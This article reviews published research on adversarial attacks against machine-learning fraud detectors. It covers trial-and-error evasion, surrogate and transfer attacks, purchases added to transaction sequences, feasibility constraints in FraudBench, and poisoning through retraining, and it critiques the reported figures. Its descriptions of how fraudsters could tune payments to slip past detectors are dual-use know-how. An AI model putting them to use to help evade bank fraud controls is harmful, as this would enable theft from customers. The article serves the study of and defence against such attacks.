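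Because the rates are running averages, they understate how well the attack worked by the end. In the first row, the forest accepted about 15% of the first 300 frauds, 46% of the next 700 and 88% of the last 3,000. The last figure is slightly higher than the one for mimicry. But this attacker could set the aggregated features at will, which in practice would take detailed knowledge of the card's and the terminal's past transactions.

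Lunghi and colleagues' conclusion that FRAUD-RLA consistently beats mimicry is nearly right for neural networks but not for random forests. Across all the datasets, FRAUD-RLA had the higher average success rate over 4,000 frauds in 34 of 41 settings against neural networks, but in only 25 of 41 against random forests. Mimicry did better mainly when the attacker controlled most of the features. In one artificial problem, it got every fraud past the random forest, compared with 53% for FRAUD-RLA.

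On the real card payments, the forest was easier to fool. Even when the attacker controlled only a quarter of the features, 64% to 69% of the frauds got past it. This result is hard to interpret because the dataset's features are anonymised and the researchers picked the controllable ones at random, which gave the attacker a combination of powers that no real attacker has.

All the detectors learned from equal numbers of frauds and genuine transactions. Judging by its precision and recall, the forest trained on simulated data flagged about 4% of the genuine transactions. A bank that can review only 1% of all payments would have to raise its threshold and let more fraud through. The attacker also learned the outcome of every payment immediately, and the detector never changed during the 4,000 attempts. The researchers say that FRAUD-RLA can't be used as it stands, partly because it ignores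 limits on how often a fraudster can try without raising an alarm.

### Why an attack on one model can fool another

An attacker who wants to avoid thousands of trial payments can learn on another model instead. Like the surrogate attack, this depends on transferability. Two models that learn the same task from similar data tend to place the boundary between fraud and genuine payments in similar places, because they have to separate much the same examples. Most competent models will pass a fraud that has been moved well into the region where genuine payments cluster, but if the change only exploits a quirk of one model, another will probably still catch the fraud.

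Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, tested whether an attack on a logistic regression transfers to a random forest. They used the same 2013 card payments, a set of 284,807 transactions that includes 492 frauds. They attacked the logistic regression with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every feature by the same amount in whichever direction increases the model's error. The model's recall fell from 92% to 56%. They then gave the random forest 36 of the altered frauds that had fooled the logistic regression. The random forest had caught about 95% of the unaltered frauds, but it classified 34 of these 36 (94%) as legitimate.

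The 94% covers only the altered frauds that had fooled the first model, which were fewer than half of those altered. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 98%. The attack also lowered the logistic regression's precision from 17% to 11%, because the model caught fewer frauds. The model still raised the same number of false alarms, more than 400, since the attack altered no genuine payments.

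Both models learned from the same data, so the experiment doesn't represent an outsider who has to use different data. The changes also weren't feasible, because a customer can't directly set most of the features in this dataset, which are mathematical combinations of the original ones. In one successful example, the attack changed each feature by 2.2. The time changed by 2.2 seconds and the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53, but several of the anonymised features changed by many times their original value. Fok and colleagues take the small changes in time and amount as a sign that the attack targets the abstract features. A simpler explanation is that the method changed every feature by the same number, regardless of its units.

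In the experiment by Carminati and colleagues, transfer from a neural network to a random forest was far weaker, at 16.1%. A wider comparison suggests that such differences are normal. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested every pairing of nine models on data about loans, phishing websites and hospital patients, using attacks that had to keep the data valid. For some of the loan results, the table shows the share of attacked records that the target still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. VIME and STG are neural networks, and TabPFNv2 is a large model pretrained on synthetic tables.

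| Model used to build the attack | Random forest as target | XGBoost as target |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.6% | 67.9% |
| Random forest | 27.5% | 42.1% |
| XGBoost | 39.2% | 10.3% |
| VIME | 6.5% | 10.2% |
| STG | 55.4% | 58.5% |
| TabPFNv2 | 30.8% | 32.7% |

The attack built on VIME did more damage to the random forest than a direct attack on the forest. A forest has no gradient, so a direct attack has to search by trial and error, while an attack on a neural network can also follow the gradient. The lack of a gradient therefore offers little protection if the attacker can build a suitable neural network, but the attacker would have to know which network is suitable. STG was almost useless for attacking either target, and VIME was much less effective on the phishing data, where the forest still classified 80.5% of the attacked records correctly, compared with 95.9% before the attack.

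Models like TabPFNv2 could reduce how much data an attacker needs, because they can handle a new task from a modest set of labelled examples without further training. Djilani and colleagues gave the attacker a tenth of the examples that the target model used. This attacker did almost as well on the hospital data as one who had all the examples, though the full set helped more on the phishing data. In both cases, the examples still came from the target's own data.

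Transfer attacks may have less effect on anomaly detectors than on supervised models. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Attack-Based Security Evaluation Framework for Credit Card Fraud Detection Models*, attacked eight models on two real datasets. All six supervised models largely lost their ability to recognise fraud, while the two unsupervised models were less affected. An attack that makes one model classify a fraudulent payment as genuine may not make the payment look any more normal to a detector that was never trained to separate the two.

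### Adding purchases to a customer's history

Some models take the sequence of a customer's transactions as input instead of a fixed set of aggregated features. An attacker who can spend from the account can't change past payments but can add new ones to the end of the sequence.

Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, tested this on data from three financial institutions. Two of the models they attacked predicted a customer's age group, one predicted whether a customer would leave, and one predicted whether a borrower would default. None was built to detect fraud. Each transaction consisted of a code for the type of shop, an amount and a time. The bank's model was trained on 65% of the data, and the attacker trained a substitute model on the remaining 35%.

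They chose the added purchases in two main ways. In the generative attack, a model trained on transaction sequences generates plausible purchases, and the attacker keeps the set that most disturbs the substitute. In the gradient attack, the attacker calculates which change would disturb the substitute most, then picks the closest real type of purchase. The generative attack added two purchases and the gradient attack four, except on the loan data, where both added six. In the table, "same design" means that the substitute and the target were the same type of neural network. The figures are the share of the target's predictions that changed.

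| Prediction | Generative, same design | Generative, different designs | Gradient, same design | Gradient, different designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, first dataset | 51% | 60% | 53% | 70% |
| Age group, second dataset | 75% | 18% | 81% | 20% |
| Customer leaving | 38% | 50% | 54% | 57% |
| Loan default | 27% | 35% | 56% | 36% |

Fursov and colleagues say in summary that no more than two changes, on average, fool a model at least 80% of the time. In their main black-box comparison, where both models had the same design, the only result that met this claim came from a version of the generative attack that adds purchases one at a time. It changed 88% of the predictions on the second age dataset. With another pair of designs, not shown in the table, two purchases from the ordinary generative attack changed 91% of the predictions on the first age dataset. They also write that attacks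 work much less well when the two models differ in design. In the table, that is true of the second age dataset and of the gradient attack on loans, but the other results improved.

Some of these predictions were easy to change. The model for the first age dataset was right only 56% of the time before the attack, and the attack counted as successful if it changed the prediction to any of the three other age groups. A fraudster needs a particular change, from "fraud" to "genuine". The figures also count changes in both directions. On the loan data, they combine risky borrowers reclassified as safe with safe borrowers reclassified as risky, so a bank can't use them to work out how often either error would occur.

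The added purchases could be cheap. Raising the limit on the amount from 300 to 100,000 did not consistently help the attacks, and the researchers concluded that the model relied mostly on the type of shop. Making the model misclassify customers with long histories was harder and took more added purchases. The gradient attack kept choosing the same few types of purchase, most of which the customer had never made before, and a separately trained classifier recognised nearly all of the resulting sequences.

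Banks and payment companies now use much larger sequence models than these. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business payments, describes PRAGMA, a family of models trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users and adapted to fraud detection, among other tasks. *TREASURE* (Yeh and Saini, 2025) reports that a model from Visa improved the detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over the systems in use. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a four-month live trial at the payments company Ant International, a model with about 7 billion parameters reduced the loss rate by 38% compared with the company's XGBoost model.

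A search found no published attacks on these newer models. The closest test from 2026, in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, uses a different kind of model, which examines the network of payments between accounts. In this white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, the transactions and their labels, and redirects payments to different receiving accounts. It is still unknown whether two or four extra purchases would mislead a model such as PRAGMA or TREASURE. We can't infer the answer from the size of these models or from 2021 results on small networks that predicted people's ages.

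### What the attacker pays

Trial and error saves the attacker the trouble of getting data but uses up cards. FRAUD-RLA assumes that a refusal also blocks the card, so its evasion rates translate into approximate losses. These are the refusals on the simulated data when both the customer's and the terminal's features are hidden:

| Detector | First 300 frauds | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
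| Random forest | 228 | 750 | 2,880 |
| Neural network | 60 | 70 | 120 |

The attacker loses about 60 cards while learning against the neural network and few after that. Against the random forest, the attacker hardly improves and loses between two and three cards for every accepted payment, so attacking it makes sense only if cards are very cheap or each accepted payment is large.

The refused payments also use up the bank's reviews. The invented bank described earlier reviews 10,000 payments a month, and 2,880 crude frauds would take up more than a quarter of those reviews. The bank would then review fewer of the subtler frauds, but also fewer genuine payments, so fewer honest customers would face a false alarm.

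A transfer attack needs no trial payments, so the first payment the bank sees can already be a theft. However, the attacker needs data and can't be sure the attack will work. In the loan experiment, the random forest still classified either 6.5% or 55.4% of the attacked records correctly, depending on the choice between two neural networks. An attacker can't tell which case applies without submitting payments to the bank and risking the loss of cards or accounts.

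To add purchases, the attacker needs control of the account for longer. They have to make several payments before the one that matters, the bank's detector scores each of them, and the customer may notice a purchase they didn't make. The attacker also has to add purchases again for every new victim, whereas FRAUD-RLA can use what it has learned on the next card.

None of the three main papers measures how quickly a real bank blocks accounts or changes its detector. That speed matters most for trial-and-error attacks. Biarese's simulated bank retrains its detector every two weeks, so an attacker would have to make about 286 attempts a day to fit in 4,000 before the next retraining. A bank may also accept a payment at first and freeze the account a day later, after an analyst reviews it. By then, FRAUD-RLA would have recorded the payment as a success and made similar payments more likely.

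## How many of these attacks would work against a real bank?

No bank has published a figure, but researchers can measure how many attacks on a model still succeed after excluding those no fraudster could carry out. That number is often much smaller than the reported success rate, though a careless check can make it look far too small.

An attack can change a model's prediction and still fail. The altered record has to be valid, because a bank's software can reject a payment with a negative amount before any detector scores it. The attacker also has to control the fields that change. A thief can choose an amount but can't edit the bank's record of when the account was opened. Finally, an analyst reviewing a flag or the customer reading a statement may notice the fraud.

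Many studies skip some of these conditions. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies of attacks on models that use data in rows and columns, as fraud detectors do. All 53 measured how often the attack fooled the model, and 44 gave some thought to whether the altered records were possible. But only 33 froze the fields that an attacker can't change, and 28 kept linked fields consistent. Thirteen did both and also kept each field within its permitted type and range. Eleven considered whether the record would look plausible to a person, and one measured success by the money the bank lost.

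### One attack under four sets of rules

Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to measure how much these conditions change the results. They used four public datasets: the 2013 European card payments from the earlier experiments, online card payments (IEEE-CIS), simulated card payments (Sparkov), and loans from the American company Lending Club.

The researchers' main attack, CAPGD, is a white-box gradient method, which they ran against a neural network. In each of ten steps, it computes a change that should increase the model's error. No feature may end up more than 0.1 from its original value. The researchers first standardized the numerical features, so for these 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation. If payment amounts had a standard deviation of $200, the attack could change an amount by up to $20.

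They evaluated the attack in four ways:

- **No constraints.** The attack changes whatever it likes within the limit, whether or not the result is a valid record.
- **Filter.** The attack runs as before, and the researchers discard the invalid records afterwards.
- **Repair.** After every step, the program turns the record back into a valid one, and the attack continues from there.
- **Repair and mask.** The program also blocks changes to fields that the attacker doesn't control.

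If *x*ₜ is the record after *t* steps, the unconstrained attack computes the next version as

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Limit(*x*ₜ + Δ)

where Limit pulls back any feature that has moved too far. The third version adds the repair, which mathematicians call a projection:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Repair(Limit(*x*ₜ + Δ))

The fourth version multiplies each proposed change by an entry of the mask *m*, which is 1 for a field the attacker controls and 0 for any other:

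*x*ₜ₊₁ = Repair(Limit(*x*ₜ + *m* × Δ))

What the repair does depends on the data. A Lending Club record contains the loan amount *L*, the monthly interest rate *r*, the number of months *n* and the monthly instalment, which must satisfy

instalment = *L* × *r*(1 + *r*)ⁿ / ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. Suppose the attack lowers the loan to $9,500 and raises the instalment to $340. No real loan has those terms, so the repair keeps the new loan amount and changes the instalment to $315.54, the correct figure for a $9,500 loan.

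In the card data, the main repair is to categories such as the type of card. The model receives the card type as a group of numbers, with a 1 for the correct type and a 0 for the others. The repair sets the largest number in the group to 1 and the rest to 0.

Take an invented record with four features: a scaled amount, "credit card", "debit card" and the bank's internal risk score.

| Stage | Amount | Credit | Debit | Risk score |
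|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Proposed change | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| No constraints | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Repair | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Repair and mask | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

The unconstrained record describes a card that is nine tenths credit and one tenth debit. The repair makes the record valid, but the attacker can still lower the bank's own risk score until the mask is applied. Only the last row shows a feasible attack, meaning a valid record in which the attacker has changed only what they control.

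The example also shows a limit of the experiment. A change of 0.1 can never make "debit" larger than "credit", so the repair always restores the original category, whereas a real thief could use a different kind of card or shop.

### Constraints can reveal an attack as well as stop it

The table shows how many changed predictions came with a valid record, averaged over three runs. Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that, which makes it possible to estimate how many frauds or defaults each test set contained.

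| Dataset | Frauds or defaults tested | No constraints, or filter | Repair | Repair and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | about 5,400 defaults | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | about 410 frauds | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | about 155 frauds | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| 2013 card payments | about 10 frauds | 0 | not run | not run |

On the Lending Club data, the unconstrained attack changed thousands of predictions, but it almost always broke the instalment formula or another rule. A lender that filtered out the invalid records would find 3.7 successful attacks and might wrongly conclude that its model was safe. The attack failed only because it didn't take the rules into account. When the program enforced them at every step, the same attack with the same limit produced 2,832.3 valid changes.

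The mask increased the count from 2,071.0, even though it takes options away from the attacker. This is because the share of changed predictions that came with valid records was 73% with the repair alone and 100% with the mask. The attack therefore changed about 2,830 predictions in both cases. The mask probably stopped the attack from making records invalid through fields that the repair didn't cover, for example by giving a borrower more open credit accounts than accounts in total.

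The mask had the opposite effect on the IEEE-CIS data, where it cut the count from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues explain that the model relied largely on fields outside the attacker's control. This suggests that banks can make attacks harder by using detectors that depend on facts a thief can't alter. But the researchers chose which fields to freeze, and they call their choice conservative. An attacker who controlled more of the fields would presumably achieve a count between the two figures.

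Even if every change in the last column were a fraud that now passed as genuine, the attack would have got about 1% of the frauds through on IEEE-CIS and 8% on Sparkov. The same calculation gives 53% for defaults on Lending Club.

### What a changed prediction may hide

Those percentages are upper limits because Zeng and colleagues count changes in both directions. Their attack uses each record's true label to push the model towards the wrong answer, so it can make genuine payments look fraudulent as well as making frauds look genuine. A second attack on the Sparkov data changed 163 of the neural network's predictions, but the test set contained only about 155 frauds. At least a few of the 163 were therefore probably genuine payments that the attack had made look fraudulent.

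A thief has no reason to alter an honest customer's payment and usually can't. Someone who wanted to overwhelm a bank with false alarms would have a reason, but would still need access to those payments. The published totals don't separate frauds made to look honest from honest payments made to look fraudulent, so a bank can't use them to calculate either its missed frauds or its false alarms.

The largest number in the table is for Lending Club, whose data has the least to do with payments. Its model predicts whether a borrower will default, and many people who default applied honestly and later lost a job or fell ill. Loan applicants also state their own income and the purpose of the loan, so a dishonest applicant can falsify more than a thief making a bank transfer can. The jump from 3.7 to 2,832.3 is strong evidence against testing by filter, but it is little help in estimating how many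 fraudulent payments would get through.

The 2013 card payments also provide little evidence, because each test set contained only about ten frauds. The attack changed no predictions. The neural network's PR-AUC fell from 0.683 to 0.598, but the results varied so much between the three runs that the fall could easily be chance.

A count of changed predictions can also be too low for a bank that flags the top 1% of its payments, because a fraud can drop out of the top 1% while the model's yes-or-no prediction stays the same. On Sparkov, the attack with repair and mask changed only 13 predictions, yet PR-AUC fell from 0.626 to 0.501. Limiting changes to a tenth of a standard deviation may hide more successful attacks, because a thief might be willing to halve the amount to avoid detection. Zeng and colleagues describe the limit as a standard stress test and leave attacks measured in money to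 future work.

Some of the "valid" records may still be impossible, because FraudBench treats each record separately, without the customer's other payments. If the mask froze a 30-day sum while the attack changed the amount, no series of payments could match the result, and the rules listed for the card datasets wouldn't catch it. The Milan researchers avoided this problem by starting from raw transactions.

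### The safest model depends on the test

Zeng and colleagues also compared three kinds of model using Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradient. The ensemble in the table averages the scores of a logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network. The figures are PR-AUC under attack, so higher is better for the bank.

| Dataset and rules | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
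| IEEE-CIS, no constraints | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| IEEE-CIS, filter | 0.432 | 0.548 | 0.516 |
| Lending Club, no constraints | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.139 |
| Lending Club, filter | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov, no constraints | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.074 |
| Sparkov, filter | 0.625 | 0.678 | 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, the order reverses. The neural network comes first without constraints and last after filtering. On Lending Club, the ensemble overtakes XGBoost by only 0.007. XGBoost stays first on Sparkov, where the neural network moves from last to second.

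Before any attack, the neural network scored 0.433, 0.308 and 0.626 on the three datasets, and its scores in the filter rows are almost exactly the same. The paper describes the filtered score as computed on the valid altered records. But in the gradient attack on IEEE-CIS, practically no altered record was valid, and the filtered score still equalled the unattacked one. The filtered score must therefore include the original records in place of the discarded ones.

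So the reversal on IEEE-CIS is mainly a contrast between a model's resistance to impossible attacks and its ordinary skill at finding fraud. A bank choosing a detector needs to know how well each model resists feasible attacks, but FraudBench doesn't compare them on this. The researchers ran Square Attack only without constraints and with the filter. They report no result for XGBoost with repairs and a mask, even though they chose XGBoost because working fraud systems commonly use such models.

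The choice of attack can matter as much as the rules. On the 2013 card payments, XGBoost kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack, but HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions, reduced it to 0.002. The researchers left HopSkipJump out of their ranking because it required too much computation to run on all of the data.

### A test on a working system

The closest thing to a field test is in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), for which Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues submitted altered frauds to a fraud detection system in daily use. The researchers, who worked at Sony, kept the system's purpose and owner secret, so it may not have belonged to a bank.

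The researchers assumed a well-informed attacker, who had the training data and used it to build a surrogate detector but didn't know what type of model the real system used. They justified this assumption by saying that each layer of a system should be secure even if another fails.

Cartella and colleagues developed the method on a public set of 1,000 German loan applications, treating the 300 rejected ones as fraud. Standard attack software failed on every application because it stopped as soon as the model's risk score fell below 0.5, whereas this model rejected anything above 0.192. When they gave the software the correct threshold, the success rate rose to 100% for all three attack methods they tried. In these tests the attacker could query the target model itself as often as necessary, so the 100% doesn't measure how well an attack built on a surrogate model would do.

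At first, many of the altered applications contained impossible values, including 87% of those produced by one method. The researchers fixed this by rounding numbers and restoring categories, much as FraudBench does. They also froze four fields, including the applicant's age and credit history, using a list of ones and zeros that works like the mask. Even with these changes, all three methods succeeded every time.

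To make the changes harder for an analyst to notice, the researchers put a price on altering each field. If *v* is the field's importance to the model, the price per unit of change is

α + β*v* for a field that analysts check, and β(1 − *v*) for one that they don't

where α and β are weights that the researchers set. The cheapest fields to alter are those that matter to the model but that nobody looks at. Without these prices, one method changed 592 checked fields across 82 applications, or about seven in each. With the prices and the frozen fields, it changed 228, fewer than three in each. Another method barely improved, from 159 to 153.

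These counts measure visibility only indirectly. The researchers guessed that analysts would check ten of the twenty fields, and they don't report testing whether analysts could spot the altered applications. Changing a single field, the status of the applicant's current account, turned one application from a rejection into an acceptance. A lender might be able to verify the account in minutes, even though a one-field change looks inconspicuous.

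Cartella and colleagues submitted 44 altered frauds to the working system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original transaction, but automatically accepted only six (13.6%). With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 27%.

The six successes show that an attack built on a surrogate can get past a detector in real use, at least when the attacker has the detector's training data. Another 29 altered frauds scored lower but not low enough to pass, and the remaining nine didn't score lower. The test couldn't show whether the altered frauds would have fooled an analyst, because the six that passed never reached one. The 13.6% is also hard to compare with the evasion rates of 60% or more in the Italian bank study, where the frauds were synthetic and the attacker submitted only those that had passed a surrogate.

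### Do criminals use learned evasion?

Fraudsters constantly adapt without machine learning. They change the amount or timing of a payment after a refusal, copy a customer's habits and share what works. The identity-checking company AU10TIX has described "repeaters", who submit many slightly different fake identities to find out which pass. Attackers who use learned evasion go further by training a surrogate detector or letting a program such as FRAUD-RLA learn from the bank's responses.

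A search of public sources found no confirmed case of criminals using learned evasion against a bank's fraud detector. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues from three case studies and other evidence that real attackers get past machine learning systems with simple tactics. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection. The lack of evidence for gradient attacks covers only part of the problem, because neither FRAUD-RLA nor a surrogate random forest needs the gradient of the bank's model.

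Attacks reported as "real-world" were not necessarily carried out by criminals. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews a collection of such reports, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some cases, academics had attacked a live system without malice. In others, a criminal would have had the means and a motive, but nobody had necessarily confirmed that a criminal had carried out the attack.

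In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) cite reports of evasion in practice, though not specifically at banks. They also surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that research often overstates what attackers can do. For example, research on black-box attacks tends to assume more queries than a real system would allow. The same objection applies to an attack that needs thousands of trial payments.

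The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the attacks don't happen. When a fraud gets past the detection system, the bank usually finds out from the customer, and the payment looks the same whether a person guessed the amount or a program chose it. Banks also have good reasons to keep successful attacks quiet, as Cartella and colleagues did with their own. Much of the evidence dates from 2022 and 2023, when writing the necessary software took more skill than it does now.

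A better reason to expect learned evasion to be rare is that criminals have easier methods. A fraudster who persuades a customer to send the money needs no stolen training data, and the payment comes from the customer's usual device.

Lunghi and colleagues, one of whom worked at the payments company Worldline, warn against both underestimating and overestimating the threat. A bank that underestimates it may have no defence against a capable attacker, while one that overestimates it may make its detector more robust but less accurate, leading to false alarms or missed ordinary fraud every day. They ask how many cards an attacker would need to pose a realistic threat. The later FRAUD-RLA experiments provide a partial answer for simulated detectors that never change, but nobody has published an answer for a working bank.

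## What happens when a detector is retrained on fraud it missed?

A fraud that the detector misses enters the next training set labelled as genuine. As Biarese points out, a successful evasion attack on a regularly retrained detector is therefore also a poisoning attack. The bank adds the misleading example itself, so the attacker doesn't have to break into the training data.

### Why banks keep retraining

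Banks retrain their detectors to keep up with changes in customers' habits, which researchers call concept drift. Habits can change across a whole customer base within a year. In the Milan master's thesis *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2022), Ventura studied transfers at an Italian bank from December 2012 to September 2013. Customers made the fewest transfers in February, when the average amount jumped, and made most of their transfers in summer.

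Ventura's simulated bank retrains every one or two weeks and gives recent payments more weight:

weight = e^(−*t* / 4,380)

where *t* is the payment's age in hours. Since 4,380 hours is half a year, a six-month-old payment counts 37% as much as a new one, and a two-week-old payment counts 93% as much. This helps the detector keep up with customers, but it also favours the attacker, whose frauds are among the newest records.

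### A boundary that moves

In an invented example, a detector classifies payments to unfamiliar recipients by amount alone. It sets its threshold halfway between the largest payment labelled genuine, €400, and the smallest labelled fraudulent, €1,200, so it flags anything above €800. The attacker makes one payment per round, and the bank retrains the detector after each round.

| Round | Boundary | Fraud that passes | Boundary after retraining |
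|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €800 | €700 | €950 |
| 2 | €950 | €900 | €1,050 |
| 3 | €1,050 | €1,000 | €1,100 |
| 4 | €1,100 | €1,080 | €1,140 |

The attacker takes €3,680 in the four frauds. If the bank had never retrained, the attacker could have made four payments just under €800 and taken almost €3,200. Most of the loss therefore comes from evasion alone, and the boundary's movement under retraining adds about €480.

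Known frauds limit the damage, since the boundary can't rise past €1,200 while the records contain a labelled fraud of that size. Failed attempts help the bank too. If the attacker had tried €1,000 in the second round, the detector would have flagged it, and the next boundary would have been €850 instead of €1,050.

A real detector learns from hundreds of thousands of payments, so one fraud moves its decision boundary much less. But even without retraining, undetected frauds change the victim's aggregated features, as the €1,400 transfer did in the earlier example.

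### Two months of fraud against thirty customers

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues report what they believe is the first study of poisoning attacks on fraud detectors. They belong to the Milan group that developed the surrogate attack, and they again used transfers from an Italian bank. The simulated bank had 475,767 transfers from 2014 and 2015, and the attacker had an older set of 588,211. Most of the frauds were synthetic, but the newer set included some real ones.

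The researchers attacked six detectors. The first four were a random forest, XGBoost, a neural network and a logistic regression. The fifth was a support vector machine that, like the logistic regression, used a weighted sum of features to separate fraud from genuine payments. The sixth combined the random forest with an autoencoder, a neural network used here to detect anomalies.

The white-box, grey-box and black-box attackers have the same knowledge as in the group's earlier study. The white-box and grey-box attackers also know when the bank retrains its detector.

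In each round, the attacker drafts frauds that suit the victim's habits and tests them on a surrogate detector, as in the earlier attack. If the surrogate rejects a fraud, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again, giving up once the amount is too small to be worth stealing. When the attacker lacked full knowledge, about nine in ten drafts failed this test. The attacker submits the frauds that pass to the bank. If the bank's detector flags one, the bank freezes the account and the attack on that customer ends. Otherwise, the attacker waits for the next retraining and returns with more and larger frauds.

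The researchers compared a greedy strategy, which raises the amounts quickly, with a medium and a conservative one. Each simulation lasted two months and had thirty victims, and they averaged the results of three runs. The table shows the results of the greedy strategy against a bank that retrains its detector every two weeks. "Customers protected" is the share of victims for whom the detector caught at least one fraud, and "false alarms" is the share of genuine payments that it flagged in tests before the attack.

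| Detector | False alarms | Customers protected, black-box | Stolen, black-box | Stolen, grey-box | Stolen, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 7.3% | 91% | €65,107 | €105,473 | €347,093 |
| Combined system | 9.4% | 84% | €62,549 | €60,338 | €279,612 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | 71% | €264,530 | €190,480 | €468,046 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | 60% | €273,443 | €310,000 | €488,120 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | 70% | €238,913 | €371,697 | €871,092 |
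| Support vector machine | 4.4% | 57% | €349,876 | €304,903 | €1,029,231 |

### Caught often, but not soon enough

Paladini and colleagues summarise the detection rate across all strategies as 55% to 91% for attackers with partial or no knowledge, though the lowest figure in their detailed results is 53%. These attackers still stole an average of €41,995 to €388,342, or about €1,400 to €12,900 per victim. The totals include money from customers the bank never protected, so they don't show how much a victim typically lost before the bank intervened.

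In 34 of the 36 combinations of detector, strategy and limited knowledge, at least half of the bank's detections came in the first two weeks, before the first retraining. The attacker then continued to target the remaining customers.

An attacker with full knowledge was never caught and stole more from every detector than an attacker with limited knowledge did. In the group's earlier evasion study, full knowledge didn't always increase the amount stolen, because the attacker had to give up so many planned frauds. In this study, a single flagged payment ends the attack on a customer, so an attacker who is never flagged can keep stealing larger amounts for two months.

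The random forest and the combined system lost the least to attackers with limited knowledge, but they also raised the most false alarms. At the invented bank with a million payments a month, the random forest would flag about 73,000 genuine ones, but the bank's analysts can review only 10,000 payments in total. The experiment can't show how much of the forest's resistance comes from its design and how much from flagging so many payments.

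The researchers don't report how many false alarms occurred during the undefended attack. This kind of poisoning would probably reduce them, since it trains the detector to accept more payments.

### How much of the loss comes from retraining?

The study doesn't include a detector that never retrains, so we can't subtract the loss due to evasion alone. The closest available measure is the growth in the amount stolen. When attackers had limited knowledge, that amount rose by an average of 21% to 128% a week, depending on the detector and strategy.

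The shifted boundary may explain some of this growth, but the attacker also planned to steal more in each round, and earlier frauds had already changed the victims' aggregated features. In the black-box attacks, the plan clearly affected growth, which was faster with greedier strategies against all six detectors. Against the logistic regression, for example, the weekly increase was 77% with the conservative strategy, 97% with the medium one and 128% with the greedy one.

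The study's figures also imply that attackers with limited knowledge got only 55 to 114 frauds into the dataset, or 0.01% to 0.02% of all transfers. Lunghi and colleagues had doubted that fraudsters could inject enough transactions to affect training. The Milan attack shows that a fraudster can steal a lot without injecting many transactions, but it's unclear whether about a hundred mislabelled payments noticeably moved the detector's decision boundary.

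### Weekly or fortnightly retraining

Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference between retraining every week and every two weeks, with one exception, although more frequent retraining might be expected to help the attacker if the shifted boundary caused much of the loss. The exception was the white-box attacker against the neural network, who stole €461,000 to €555,000 when the bank retrained every two weeks and €729,000 to €914,000 when it retrained every week.

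The experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. When the researchers tried ways of cleaning the training data that had no consistent effect, average losses to attackers with limited knowledge still ranged from 32% lower to 46% higher. They attribute these swings to the random choice of victims.

Ventura found a much larger effect in a follow-up with eight detectors and fifteen victims. The table shows the amounts stolen with the conservative strategy from the eleven victims who mostly sent money within Italy.

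| Detector | White-box, weekly | White-box, fortnightly | Black-box, weekly | Black-box, fortnightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €8.7 million | €2.1 million | €1.7 million | €1.5 million |
| XGBoost | €6.3 million | €1.7 million | €1.0 million | €1.2 million |
| Neural network | €8.1 million | €2.1 million | €1.0 million | €1.2 million |
| Logistic regression | €11.3 million | €2.7 million | €1.6 million | €1.7 million |
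| Support vector machine | €5.6 million | €1.0 million | €0.5 million | €0.5 million |

The ratios are more useful than the amounts. The attacker takes €11.3 million from eleven people, or about €1 million from each, so the simulation can't have limited thefts to what ordinary customers have in their accounts.

With full knowledge, weekly retraining let the attacker steal roughly four to six times as much. Ventura attributes this to poisoning working faster on a weekly schedule. But the attacker also follows the bank's schedule, so weekly retraining allows about eight rounds of growing thefts in two months instead of four. Suppose an attacker steals €200 in the first round and 50% more in each round than in the one before. Eight rounds bring in about €9,850 and four bring in €1,625, a sixfold difference even if the detector's decision boundary never moves.

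The black-box results support this simpler explanation. The black-box attacker doesn't know the bank's schedule and assumes weekly retraining in both cases. With the conservative strategy, the bank's actual schedule changed the amount stolen by less than 20% for all eight detectors. With the greedy strategy, the differences were larger but went in both directions. The attacker's pace seems to have mattered more than how often the bank retrained.

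Retraining less often had mixed results. In the grey-box version of the same attack, when the bank retrained every two weeks, the attacker stole less against seven of the eight detectors, but seven of the eight also protected fewer customers. On ordinary fraud, the detectors performed only slightly worse with this schedule, at least over the few months that the data cover.

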